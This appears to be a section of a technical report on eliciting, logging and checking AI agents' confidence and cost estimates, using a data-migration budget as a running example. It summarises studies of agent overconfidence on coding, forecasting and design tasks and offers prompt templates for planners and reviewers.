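A stake is the amount an agent would risk on its claim. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested stakes in a pilot study with an invented currency. GPT-5 generated 100 math and logic questions with verifiable answers, and six other models answered them. Their accuracy ranged from 22% for Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, to 97% for DeepSeek R1. Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name or its answer.

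Each forecaster completed three control runs, in which it only predicted whether an answer was right or wrong, and three betting runs, in which it also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. It started with a million coins and was instructed to maximise its final balance. It received the results after every 25 questions. Each condition produced 5,400 forecasts. Accuracy rose with the size of the stake.

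| Stake in coins | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| Over 10,000, below 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong, but those 170 made up just 3% of the total. Across the four groups, the AUROC for separating right forecasts from wrong ones was about 0.62, so the stakes overall were only modestly useful for telling them apart. Betting had no clear effect on accuracy, which was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without (p = 0.089). Accuracy improved more between the first and last rounds with betting (12.0 percentage points, compared with 2.9 without), but the betting runs had started about four points lower.

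Todasco calls the study a small pilot. It covered only mathematics and logic, with nine runs per condition, which he did by hand through web interfaces. The forecasters were judging other models' answers, so they could do well by learning which models were strong. Always betting on the four strong models and against the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, better than the average in either condition. Forecasters could also place large stakes more easily in later rounds, when their forecasts were more accurate anyway, which may explain part of the link between stake size and accuracy. An agent judging its own estimate for one migration can't rely on comparing models or learning from earlier rounds.

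Stakes at even odds are also hard to convert into probabilities. A forecaster who cares only about her expected balance should stake as much as she can whether she is 60% or 95% sure, because every extra coin staked raises that expected balance. Actual stakes therefore depend on the forecaster's bankroll, her caution and the other bets on offer, as well as her confidence. Todasco suggests that future studies use explicit probabilities and a proper scoring rule instead. The pilot compared stakes only with yes-or-no forecasts, so it doesn't show that stakes provide information that stated probabilities don't.

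Asking an agent to express its confidence as a bet does not make that confidence calibrated. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate one another and asked each to bet 0 to 100 dollars based on its chance of winning. The opening bets averaged 72.9, although the average across both sides should be 50. In debates between copies of the same model, the average was 64.1, and it fell to 50.0 when the prompt stated that the odds were exactly 50%. That figure was correct, but the result suggests that any number in a prompt may influence the answer, so a template should not include a sample answer such as "80%".

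Decision analysts test a person's interval by offering her a choice between betting that the true value lies inside it and spinning a wheel that wins with the probability she stated. If she prefers the wheel, she widens the interval until she has no preference. Product on Purpose's *Interval Calibration Check*, a guide for practitioners, warns against having a language model run this test on its own confidence, because the result would be the same self-report in different words. It also notes that no controlled study has shown that the test improves people's intervals.

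### When to ask

An agent has different information at each stage of a project such as a migration, so its confidence estimates from different stages are not interchangeable. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this point about question answering, which has fewer stages. Confidence stated before answering estimates P(correct | question), while confidence stated afterwards estimates P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

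| Moment | What the agent can use | What a manager can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before estimating | The brief | Whether to request a full plan |
| After estimating, before work starts | Quotes, assumptions and its own $40,000 estimate | Whether to approve the budget |
| During the work | Invoices and problems so far | Whether to continue |
| After the transfer, before the final invoice | Nearly all the costs | Whether to check the work further |

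For a planning estimate, the essential confidence entry is the one logged after the agent makes its estimate and before work starts. Later predictions are easier, which is another reason to score them separately. For example, once contractors have billed $45,000, the agent has much better grounds for predicting whether the total will exceed $48,000.

Studies of question answering compare the first two stages. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses one prompt that gives the model a problem and asks how likely it is to solve it, without letting it try, and another that shows the model its finished answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the two stages in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, and found that confidence was usually better after answering. On mathematics, the two proprietary models'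 average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.21. On logic problems, however, their confidence discriminated better before they answered.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* found a different result for coding tasks. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, though the differences were not statistically significant. The paper suggests that a plausible-looking patch (a proposed change to the code) can distract the agent from the task's difficulty. A tidy project plan might have the same effect, in which case it would be worth also logging the agent's confidence before it starts estimating.

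*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) has a model read a set of questions and estimate how many it could answer correctly, from 0 to 10, without answering them. The hypothesis is that answering the questions inflates confidence. For a planning estimate, you might ask an agent how many of ten similar migrations would cost at most $48,000. This seems reasonable to try, but the study used questions with known answers rather than costs.

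In the coding study, agents gave forecasts during the work, at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's steps. A live project can't follow that schedule, because nobody knows the total number of steps until the end. Fixed dates or milestones, such as the end of the test export, would work instead.

### Which agent to ask

The planning agent already has the quotes and its own reasoning in context, so asking it takes the least extra work. However, its estimate appears in the conversation as its own statement, which can raise its confidence in it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the six open models were on average 18 percentage points more confident in the same answers when these appeared as their own. For GPT-5.2 the gap was 11 points. Both figures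 are for confidence stated as a percentage, and the gaps were larger when the models stated their confidence in words.

The experiment also changed the wording of the percentage question from "the answer" to "your answer", so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of where the answer was placed. Calibration was better when the answer appeared to come from the user. But lowering every confidence by the same amount would also improve an overconfident model's calibration, without improving its discrimination.

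A fresh instance is the same model in a new conversation. It would receive the $40,000 estimate in the user's message, so it could plausibly report lower confidence than the planning agent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test this directly, since they changed how a short answer was presented rather than removing a long planning conversation. The coding study didn't test it either, because all its forecasts came from separate agents. In that study, sharing a base model had no uniform effect on confidence. GPT-5.2-Codex was 23 points more confident in patches from its own model than in those from another, while Gemini 3 Pro was 19 points more confident in GPT's patches than in its own. A fresh instance also needs copies of the quotes and assumptions, or it will judge the plan with less information.

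The third option is to prompt a reviewer to look for faults before it gives a number. The coding study compared such reviewers with ordinary ones, and the fault-finding prompt tended to give the best calibration, although for one of the three models it merely lowered confidence across the board. Prasad and Nguyen tried a milder version in their debates, asking each model to consider both why it would win and why its opponent could. Confidence rose by about 3 points over the debate, compared with 10 or 11 points in most other set-ups.

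### Asking for the estimate ten times

A reviewer can also check an interval without asking about confidence. She gives ten fresh instances of the agent the same documents, asks each for a single cost estimate, and compares the spread of the answers with the interval in the log. Repeating only the estimate takes much less work than repeating the whole project. The table shows two invented sets of answers to compare with the logged 80% interval of $34,000–48,000.

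| | Ten estimates, in thousands of dollars | Inside the interval | Range without the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 28, 33, 36, 39, 40, 41, 45, 51, 57, 66 | 5 | 33–57 |
| Set B | 39, 39, 40, 40, 40, 40, 41, 41, 41, 42 | 10 | 39–41 |

In set A, only half of the estimates fall inside the interval, and the middle eight span $24,000, compared with $14,000 for the interval. If each run had an 80% chance of landing inside, five or fewer would do so only about 3% of the time. Seven or fewer would do so about a third of the time, so seven would not have been a concern. The reviewer should compare the runs' assumptions. She might find that only the three highest estimates include the cost of removing duplicate records. The manager can then decide whether the project includes that work, and the agent can log a new estimate.

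The migration cost $56,000, which is $14,000 more than the highest of the ten estimates in Set B, although the set seems to support the interval and might even suggest a narrower one. All ten runs used the same three contractors' quotes, none of which covered correcting faulty records, so repeating the request could not reveal the omission. Even ten sound estimates would not show how much events such as a contractor's illness might change the final bill. A spread wider than the interval is therefore a warning, but the interval may still be too narrow when the spread is small.

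Language models do make mistakes this consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 extra samples. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) reports that a detector based on variation between samples had an AUROC of only 0.46 on such errors, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied. Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions on which more than 80% of its samples agreed. The 48% figure is uncertain because Ding's data came from students' coursework that didn't record the exact model versions.

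Longer reasoning may make the problem worse, because a model's wrong answers are more likely to match when it reasons. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open model Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, sampled eight answers per problem, and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical. If three of four wrong answers were the same, for example, the chance would be one half. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so agreement between runs is still some evidence that an answer is right.

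Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. In the coding study, before the work began, three models from different companies agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Weighting the runs by confidence may not help either. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting answers by signals such as token probabilities, and none reliably beat a simple majority vote.

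A developer with access to a model's hidden layers may be able to estimate the spread without ten runs. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trained a small predictor to do this, and its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers. Because the predictor estimates the model's answers rather than the true values, it would miss an error shared by those answers, just as the ten runs did. New evidence is more likely to expose such an error. If the agent had looked at the final invoice from an earlier migration, it might have noticed that the quotes left out the corrections.

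### Three prompts for the migration

These templates combine the choices above. No study has tested them as a set, so a team should treat them as a starting point.

The first goes to the planning agent after it has made its estimate and before anyone approves the budget:

> How much in total will contractors have invoiced for this migration by 30 June 2027, according to the accounts ledger? Give three dollar amounts: one that the total has a 10% chance of falling below, one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and one that it has a 10% chance of exceeding. If you need more information, say what is missing, but still give your best answer.

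This guards against a single figure with no range, and against a range whose two ends carry unequal risks. Once the agent has replied, a second message can ask for the chance that the total is at most $48,000, as a whole number from 0 (certainly false) to 20 (certainly true). Sending this question separately keeps the $48,000 threshold from influencing the three amounts. The labels "certainly false" and "certainly true" are needed because an agent could read "0 = no confidence" as either "the claim is false" or "I have no idea".

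The second template goes to ten fresh instances that have not seen the first estimate:

> Estimate the total that contractors will have invoiced for this migration by 30 June 2027, using only the attached brief, quotes and record counts. Give one amount in dollars. Then list each cost you included, with its source, and any likely cost you found no figure for.

This is meant to avoid anchoring on the original $40,000. The list of costs lets a reviewer see whether the runs differ on the scope of the work, or match only because they used the same source.

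The third goes to a separate reviewer:

> The attached plan estimates a migration cost of $40,000. Look for ways the total invoiced by 30 June 2027 could exceed $48,000. Check each one against the attached documents and say whether you can rule it out. Then give the chance that the total is at most $48,000, as a whole number from 0 (certainly false) to 20 (certainly true).

This prompt guards against approving a plan because it looks plausible, and the phrase "the attached plan" avoids presenting the estimate as the reviewer's own work. However, the reviewer may give lower numbers for every plan, good or bad. Its answer therefore belongs in a separate entry next to the planning agent's, so that you can later compare both with the outcomes and see which agent better identified the plans that went over budget.

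## Forecasts of success compared with results in coding and design tasks

Automated tests can show within minutes whether a change to a program works, so coding is the easiest area in which to compare agents' forecasts with their results. In two studies that made this comparison, agents forecast success far more often than they achieved it.

### Forecasts for 100 coding tasks

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. The tasks required changing an average of 107 lines across about four files, and a run could take about 15 minutes. Separate agents running on the same model forecast whether each attempt would succeed. Before the work, the forecaster could read the code and its history but couldn't run or change anything.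 After the work, it could also read the finished patch but not the test results.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean forecast after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean forecast after looking for faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
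| Brier score after the work | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for faults | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by predicting 50% every time. Predicting each model's actual success rate every time would have been better still, with scores between 0.17 and 0.23.

Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%. A rule that approved every patch with a forecast of at least 70% would have accepted most of the failed ones.

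The forecasts were also weak at separating successes from failures. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher for forecasts made before the work than for those made after it: 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are imprecise because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Claude's 95% confidence interval, for example, ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the early forecast one time in eight, and these comparisons weren't independent because the models attempted the same tasks. The result supports logging an early forecast but is too weak to justify preferring it to a later one.

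One task, adding a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser, shows how a finished patch might mislead a forecaster. The early forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, without being able to look it up. The later forecaster saw a patch whose logic seemed sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

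### Reviewers that look for faults

Reviewers were less overconfident when told to look for faults before giving a forecast. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 45% for fault-finding reviewers. One failed patch was a one-line fix to the book catalogue OpenLibrary. An ordinary reviewer gave it 85% because the new line resembled its neighbours, while a fault-finding reviewer traced the data, found that a later step would leave it out, and gave 25%. The extra checking raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

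The fault-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failed ones, so it improved calibration without helping anyone choose which patches to check. It reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, while a statistical correction of the model's ordinary forecasts reduced it to 0.01. But stating 35% every time would also have brought the ECE close to zero.

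Fault-finding may have helped the other two models recognise bad patches. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5 points respectively. The difference between failed and working patches was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18).

Fault-finding also reduced agreement between the models, whose shared forecasts before the work had mostly been wrong. With the fault-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks, about half as many as before, and only 38% of those shared forecasts were right. Disagreement between reviewers became more useful as a warning because it was more common.

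An approach that takes less compute is to record one forecast before the work and one after it, and use the lower. This reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Using the higher forecast gave these models their best AUROC, 0.68 and 0.65, but made them more overconfident. A reviewer who keeps both forecasts can test each rule once enough outcomes are known.

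### Paid contracts and remembered failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the models doing the tasks, rather than a separate forecaster, how confident they were. They began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, and separately tried to solve it. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

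Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for an incorrect one. Its earlier contracts, submissions and results stayed in its context, and the researchers prompted it to learn from contracts it had accepted and failed. They repeated this with 512 sequences, chosen so that the model could solve half of the tasks. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting exactly those it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

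GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts. Its confidence hardly changed as its failures accumulated, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, which raised its profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Still, every model's mean forecast of success stayed above 50%, although each could complete only half of the tasks.

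Most of the extra profit came without better discrimination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not improve with experience, but it was already above chance, so the model could profit by declining the contracts it was least confident about. For example, a model that accepts half of the contracts and solves 65% of those earns 0.65 − 0.35 = $0.30 on each accepted contract, or $0.15 on each contract offered.

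A small fall in confidence was enough to change many decisions, because the models avoided risk. Barkan and colleagues estimated how much each model's decisions implied that it valued gains and losses. At the confidence p where a model switches from declining to accepting, the two choices must be worth the same to it:

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here w is the model's profit so far and u(w) is the value its decisions place on it. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −p/(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability of success at which the model switches from declining contracts to accepting them. A risk-neutral model switches at 0.5 and weights losses and gains equally. A model that switches at 0.7 weights a lost dollar 2.3 times as heavily as a gained one. If many of its forecasts lie just above 0.7, lowering them by a few percentage points makes it decline many more contracts.

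Each model's decisions mostly followed such a threshold, so its poor results came mainly from inflated forecasts rather than from decisions that went against them. The comparison has two limits. It used only tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed, so solvable and unsolvable tasks may have been easier to tell apart than in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before stating its confidence.

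The experiment suggests showing an agent its own past entries from the conviction log, with their known outcomes, before it makes a new estimate. This would probably make some models more careful but not others, so a reviewer should compare forecasts made with and without the past entries. The log will also have no outcomes for projects that nobody approves, just as a model in the experiment learned nothing about its ability from a contract it declined.

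### Confidence during the work

An agent's confidence can rise or fall during a task without showing whether the task is going well. In the SWE-bench Pro study, separate agents read each run when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's mean forecast of success fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. GPT's and Claude's confidence changed in almost the same way on successes as on failures. Claude's forecasts fell by an average of 46 points on tasks it went on to solve and 38 points on tasks it failed.

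At the last of these checks, Claude's mean forecast was 10 percentage points below its success rate, the only average in the study that was too low. Forecasters running on the same model averaged 61% after seeing the finished patches, which was not an underestimate.

Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move the other way in some models. They ran five OpenAI and five Claude set-ups on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of repairs to existing software, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the working agent how likely it was to succeed. They told the agent in the prompt that its forecasts would be judged for accuracy, and that accuracy mattered more than completing the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

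The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they eventually solved than on tasks they eventually failed. Their discrimination therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting level as confidence in the failing tasks caught up. Several improved again when asked to reflect on the submitted answer. Only four of the ten set-ups discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

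The studies used different models and tasks, and the forecasts came from observers in one and from the agent doing the work in the other. The observers' prompt also included an instruction to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. The results don't show which difference mattered. If the migration agent's confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6 halfway through the project, the manager should check the invoices and the test export before concluding that the project is in trouble. The manager should also check them before treating a rise in confidence as a sign that the project is going well.

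### Forecasts of world events

Agents can also have too little confidence in a sound analysis. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that forecast whether New York's 2025 mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary, multiplied this by the historical ratio of 1.22, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave the event a 25% chance, but more than 2 million people voted.

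Schwarz gives three more examples. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, after identifying how this later happened. It gave a 10% chance that the US or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact between the two countries, which also happened. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, but the peso fell by only about 5%. This last forecast was too high, so it illustrates a failure to weigh the evidence but not a general tendency towards low numbers.

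These examples also use "underconfident" in an unusual way. A forecaster is normally called underconfident when its probabilities are too close to 50%. But an agent that gives an event an 8% chance is 92% confident that it won't happen, so if it does happen, the agent was confident and wrong. Schwarz objects that the agent moved away from its own reasoning, which can make a forecast too cautious or too extreme.

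The examples come from an audit of selected failures, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. Expert forecasters then examined 130 of the Opus 4.6 agent's forecasts, chosen because they had the worst scores or fell furthest behind a stronger forecaster. Even a perfectly calibrated agent will have some bad scores, since 8 in every 100 events it rates at 8% should happen. The experts found significant reasoning errors in 24 of the 130 forecasts and judged most of the forecasts high quality.

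The audit also includes a clear case of overconfidence. The agent gave a 72% chance that a Nigerian university union would begin a new national strike of at least a week. It relied on the union president's statement that the next strike would be total, but its final reasoning omitted his remark that the union would meet again before deciding. The union reached an agreement with the government and didn't strike.

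Across all the questions, the agents were fairly well calibrated. Liptay and colleagues divide the Brier score into a calibration term, where lower is better, and a refinement term, where higher is better because it measures how well the forecasts separate different outcomes:

Brier score = calibration − refinement + b × (1 − b)

Here b is the share of questions whose answer was yes. The Opus 4.6 agent had a Brier score of 0.131, a calibration term of 0.005 and a refinement term of 0.073. The last part of the formula must therefore be about 0.20, the score an agent would get by always stating the base rate. The calibration term is an average of squared gaps between forecasts and results, so 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points. In the SWE-bench Pro study, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average gap of 37 points when it reviewed finished patches.

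| Agent and task | Brier score | Score for always stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished patches | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, world events | 0.131 | about 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, finished patches | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4, world events | 0.151 | about 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, finished patches | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, world events | 0.143 | about 0.20 |

All three agents beat the base rate on world events but did much worse than the base rate on patches. Liptay and colleagues describe the agents' calibration curves as sagging like those of human forecasting platforms, and they do not report that forecasts of world events were generally underconfident. A curve that sags below the diagonal would mean that events happened less often than the agents forecast, the opposite of the pattern in most of Schwarz's examples.

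The test covered only one three-month period, and its questions were mostly about politics and economics. The agents searched a fixed collection of web pages, which makes runs repeatable but limits agents to pages collected beforehand. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) criticises this restriction in earlier benchmarks. Newer agents have continued to improve. On a successor benchmark with different questions, FutureSearch, the company behind both tests, reports a Brier score of 0.116 for Claude Opus 5 on yes-or-no questions, compared with 0.130 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores don't show whether the agents' remaining errors come from probabilities that are too high or too low.

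### Why agents judge events better than patches

The choice of model is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Models from the same three families, released fairly close together, did well at forecasting events but badly at forecasting whether patches would succeed. Calibration might have improved between versions, but the gap is large and appears in all three families.

Favouring its own work may have raised GPT's confidence in the SWE-bench Pro study, but such favouritism can't be the main cause of overconfidence in general. GPT was more confident in its own patches, but Gemini was also more confident in GPT's. Forecasts were too high in all four combinations of reviewer and patch, though this comparison covered just 25 tasks. Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence before any work existed to judge.

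The task itself is the most plausible explanation. To forecast an election or a strike, an agent can look up how often similar events have happened and what informed people expect. To forecast whether a patch works, it has to judge a model's ability and find small mistakes in code that looks finished. The agent also couldn't run the code, and probably found no record of how often similar patches had failed.

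Liptay and colleagues provide some indirect support for the importance of evidence. When they gave Opus 4.6 prepared research summaries instead of letting it search, its Brier score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 and its calibration term from 0.005 to 0.015. But none of these studies gave the same agents both kinds of task under the same conditions, so the explanation remains untested.

Averaging forecasts from different models also worked better for events. The mean of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best single agent on the same questions. In the coding study, when models agreed, they usually agreed on the wrong answer. A second model's opinion may therefore be more useful when an estimate depends on outside events than when it depends on the quality of an agent's work.

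A migration plan contains both kinds of estimate. "Contractors will invoice at most $48,000" depends largely on other people, and the agent can compare it with past invoices. "The conversion script will transfer every record correctly" is much more like a forecast about a patch, particularly if the agent wrote the script. A reviewer should score the two kinds separately, because good forecasts about invoices could otherwise hide serious overconfidence about the script.

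### Engineering designs

Two recent tests of agents' designs did not collect confidence estimates from the agents. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields, including structures, robotics, control systems and computer hardware. A model receives a list of requirements and submits a design, and software then checks whether the design meets them, mostly by simulation. For example, a simulation of a temperature controller can show how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots.

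The best model, o3, produced a passing design in 34% of attempts, and no model passed any analogue circuit task. Guo and colleagues classified the failures of three models. Missing engineering knowledge and violations of requirements stated in the task together made up roughly 55–67% of the errors, while arithmetic mistakes made up at most 9%.

EngDesign collects each model's reasoning and final design, and measures pass rates, partial scores and consistency across three attempts. Neither the response format nor the measures include the model's confidence, so the results show how often designs fail but not whether the models would have predicted those failures.

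The consistency measure does give some information about uncertainty. Of the tasks that o1 solved at least once in three attempts, it solved 62% all three times. Whether a design passed was therefore partly a matter of luck, and the confidence logged for a design should allow for this. The number of attempts also matters, since o3's pass rate on a subset of 71 tasks rose to almost 60% after ten rounds with simulator feedback. "The controller meets the requirements" could therefore be unlikely to hold on the first attempt but reasonably likely to hold by the tenth.

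In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) gave agents two hours to design and build software that predicts faults, wear or remaining life in equipment such as bearings, batteries and engines. They then tested the software on data the agents had not seen, usually from other machines. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, delivered something in every run, but in nearly one run in ten its software did worse than a simple baseline.

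Chen and colleagues describe an agent's expected score with a formula from reliability engineering, in which a part fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength:

expected score = Φ((θ − c)/σ) × Q

Here θ is the agent's ability, c is the difficulty of carrying out the design, σ is the spread of both, and Q is how good the design is once complete. Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability of finishing. The agent chooses a design using an estimate of its ability, θ + δ, where δ is the error in that estimate. If ability and difficulty are equal, the true chance of finishing is 50%, but an agent that overestimates its ability by one σ would put the chance at 84% and might choose a design that is too hard for it.

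A conviction log could help estimate δ, because stated confidence reflects the agent's view of its ability and outcomes reflect the ability itself. Chen and colleagues did not measure δ but say that doing so is their next step. They did not ask the agents how likely their designs were to work, so the study shows why this kind of confidence matters but provides no data on it.

One of Chen and colleagues' datasets shows how an agent could be confident for good reasons and still be wrong. It recorded faults in building ventilation equipment, which researchers had introduced into every unit on the same schedule. Most of the leading agents noticed that the time of a reading predicted the fault, and used this in their designs. The pattern held in tests on other units because they followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86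 out of 100 fell to about 18 or less. An agent that had tested its design only on the data it received could have reported 95% confidence, and a better prompt would not have revealed the problem.

Neither study provides direct evidence on how well agents' confidence predicts whether a design will pass its tests. Coding results are a reasonable substitute for designs that resemble a patch, such as a controller or digital circuit that must meet many exact requirements and can look right when it is wrong. For such designs, it makes sense to expect overconfidence and to ask a separate reviewer to look for faults.

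The coding results don't show how much to adjust a design forecast. If an agent gives a bracket a 75% chance of carrying its load, GPT-5.2-Codex's similar-sized error about patches doesn't justify lowering that to 35%. The agent may have run a structural simulation, whereas the forecasters in the coding study couldn't run anything. Physical tests also depend on materials and manufacturing, which have no counterpart in a software test. The coding results also don't cover matters of taste, such as whether customers will find a product attractive.

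EngDesign could provide some of the missing evidence if each model also stated its chance of meeting each requirement before the simulation. The benchmark grades 473 items, so a single pass could provide results for several hundred logged forecasts. A company can do the same with its own designs by logging a probability for each requirement before the first simulation and another before the first physical test.

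## Estimates of cost, tokens and time compared with actual use

Underestimates and overestimates have different consequences. If the migration is estimated at $40,000 and costs $56,000, the manager has to find more money. If it costs $25,000, she has only tied up funds that another project could have used. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether an agent's estimates tend to be too low or too high, and by how much.

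Much of the evidence comes from agents' estimates of their own computing, such as how many tokens or minutes a task will take. Software can count both, so researchers can check thousands of estimates with little effort. An agent's token use depends mainly on its own behaviour, whereas the cost of a project such as a migration depends on contractors, prices and the state of the old records. Only one of the tests below involves project costs in dollars and durations in weeks, and both are simulated.

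### Token forecasts before a coding task

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, asked eight models how many tokens they would need for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The forecasting agent could read the code and run existing tests but was instructed not to fix anything. It then estimated the input tokens (text the model reads) and output tokens (text it writes) for each phase of the task. Each model made three forecasts per task and separately attempted every task four times.

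The forecasts followed actual use only loosely. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens, which accounted for about 15% of the variation in use (0.39 squared). The highest correlation for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi K2, but the other models' forecasts correlated less strongly with actual use for input than for output.

A correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low, since an agent that always predicted half of the actual number would have a perfect correlation of 1. Bai and colleagues therefore also compared the predicted amounts directly with the actual ones. Most forecasts from every model were too low, especially for input tokens. The input-token forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when the actual numbers ran into the millions.

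The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of 1,268,500 tokens, which could have influenced the answers. To check this, Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example, using only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 because most other models didn't follow the instructions without it. The underestimation got worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had apparently improved the forecasts, so it can't have caused the underestimation.

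Some of the error was unavoidable, because no single forecast could match every run of the same task. When an agent attempted a task four times, the run that used the most tokens used about twice as many on average as the run that used the fewest, and the largest differences were thirtyfold. But this variation should make some forecasts too high and others too low, so it doesn't explain why most were too low.

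Human estimates of difficulty were also only weakly related to token use. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need for each task, and the rank correlation between these times and token use was 0.32. About 7% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

The cost of forecasting varied widely between models. A forecast from GPT-5.2 cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, and one from Sonnet 4.5 cost 32% as much. Forecasts from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task, without achieving the best correlations. A log could cost more than the work it describes for small coding tasks, though even an expensive forecast would be a negligible expense for a $40,000 migration.

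Bai and colleagues also asked for a confidence between 0 and 1 in the prompt, where the worked example gave 0.82. They don't compare the reported confidences with the results, which would be hard because the prompt never defined how close a forecast had to be to count as right.

### How a longer run multiplies the cost

Input tokens are hard to forecast partly because the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose the first call reads L tokens and each call adds g tokens to the conversation. Over n calls, the model reads

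total input = n × L + g × n × (n − 1)/2

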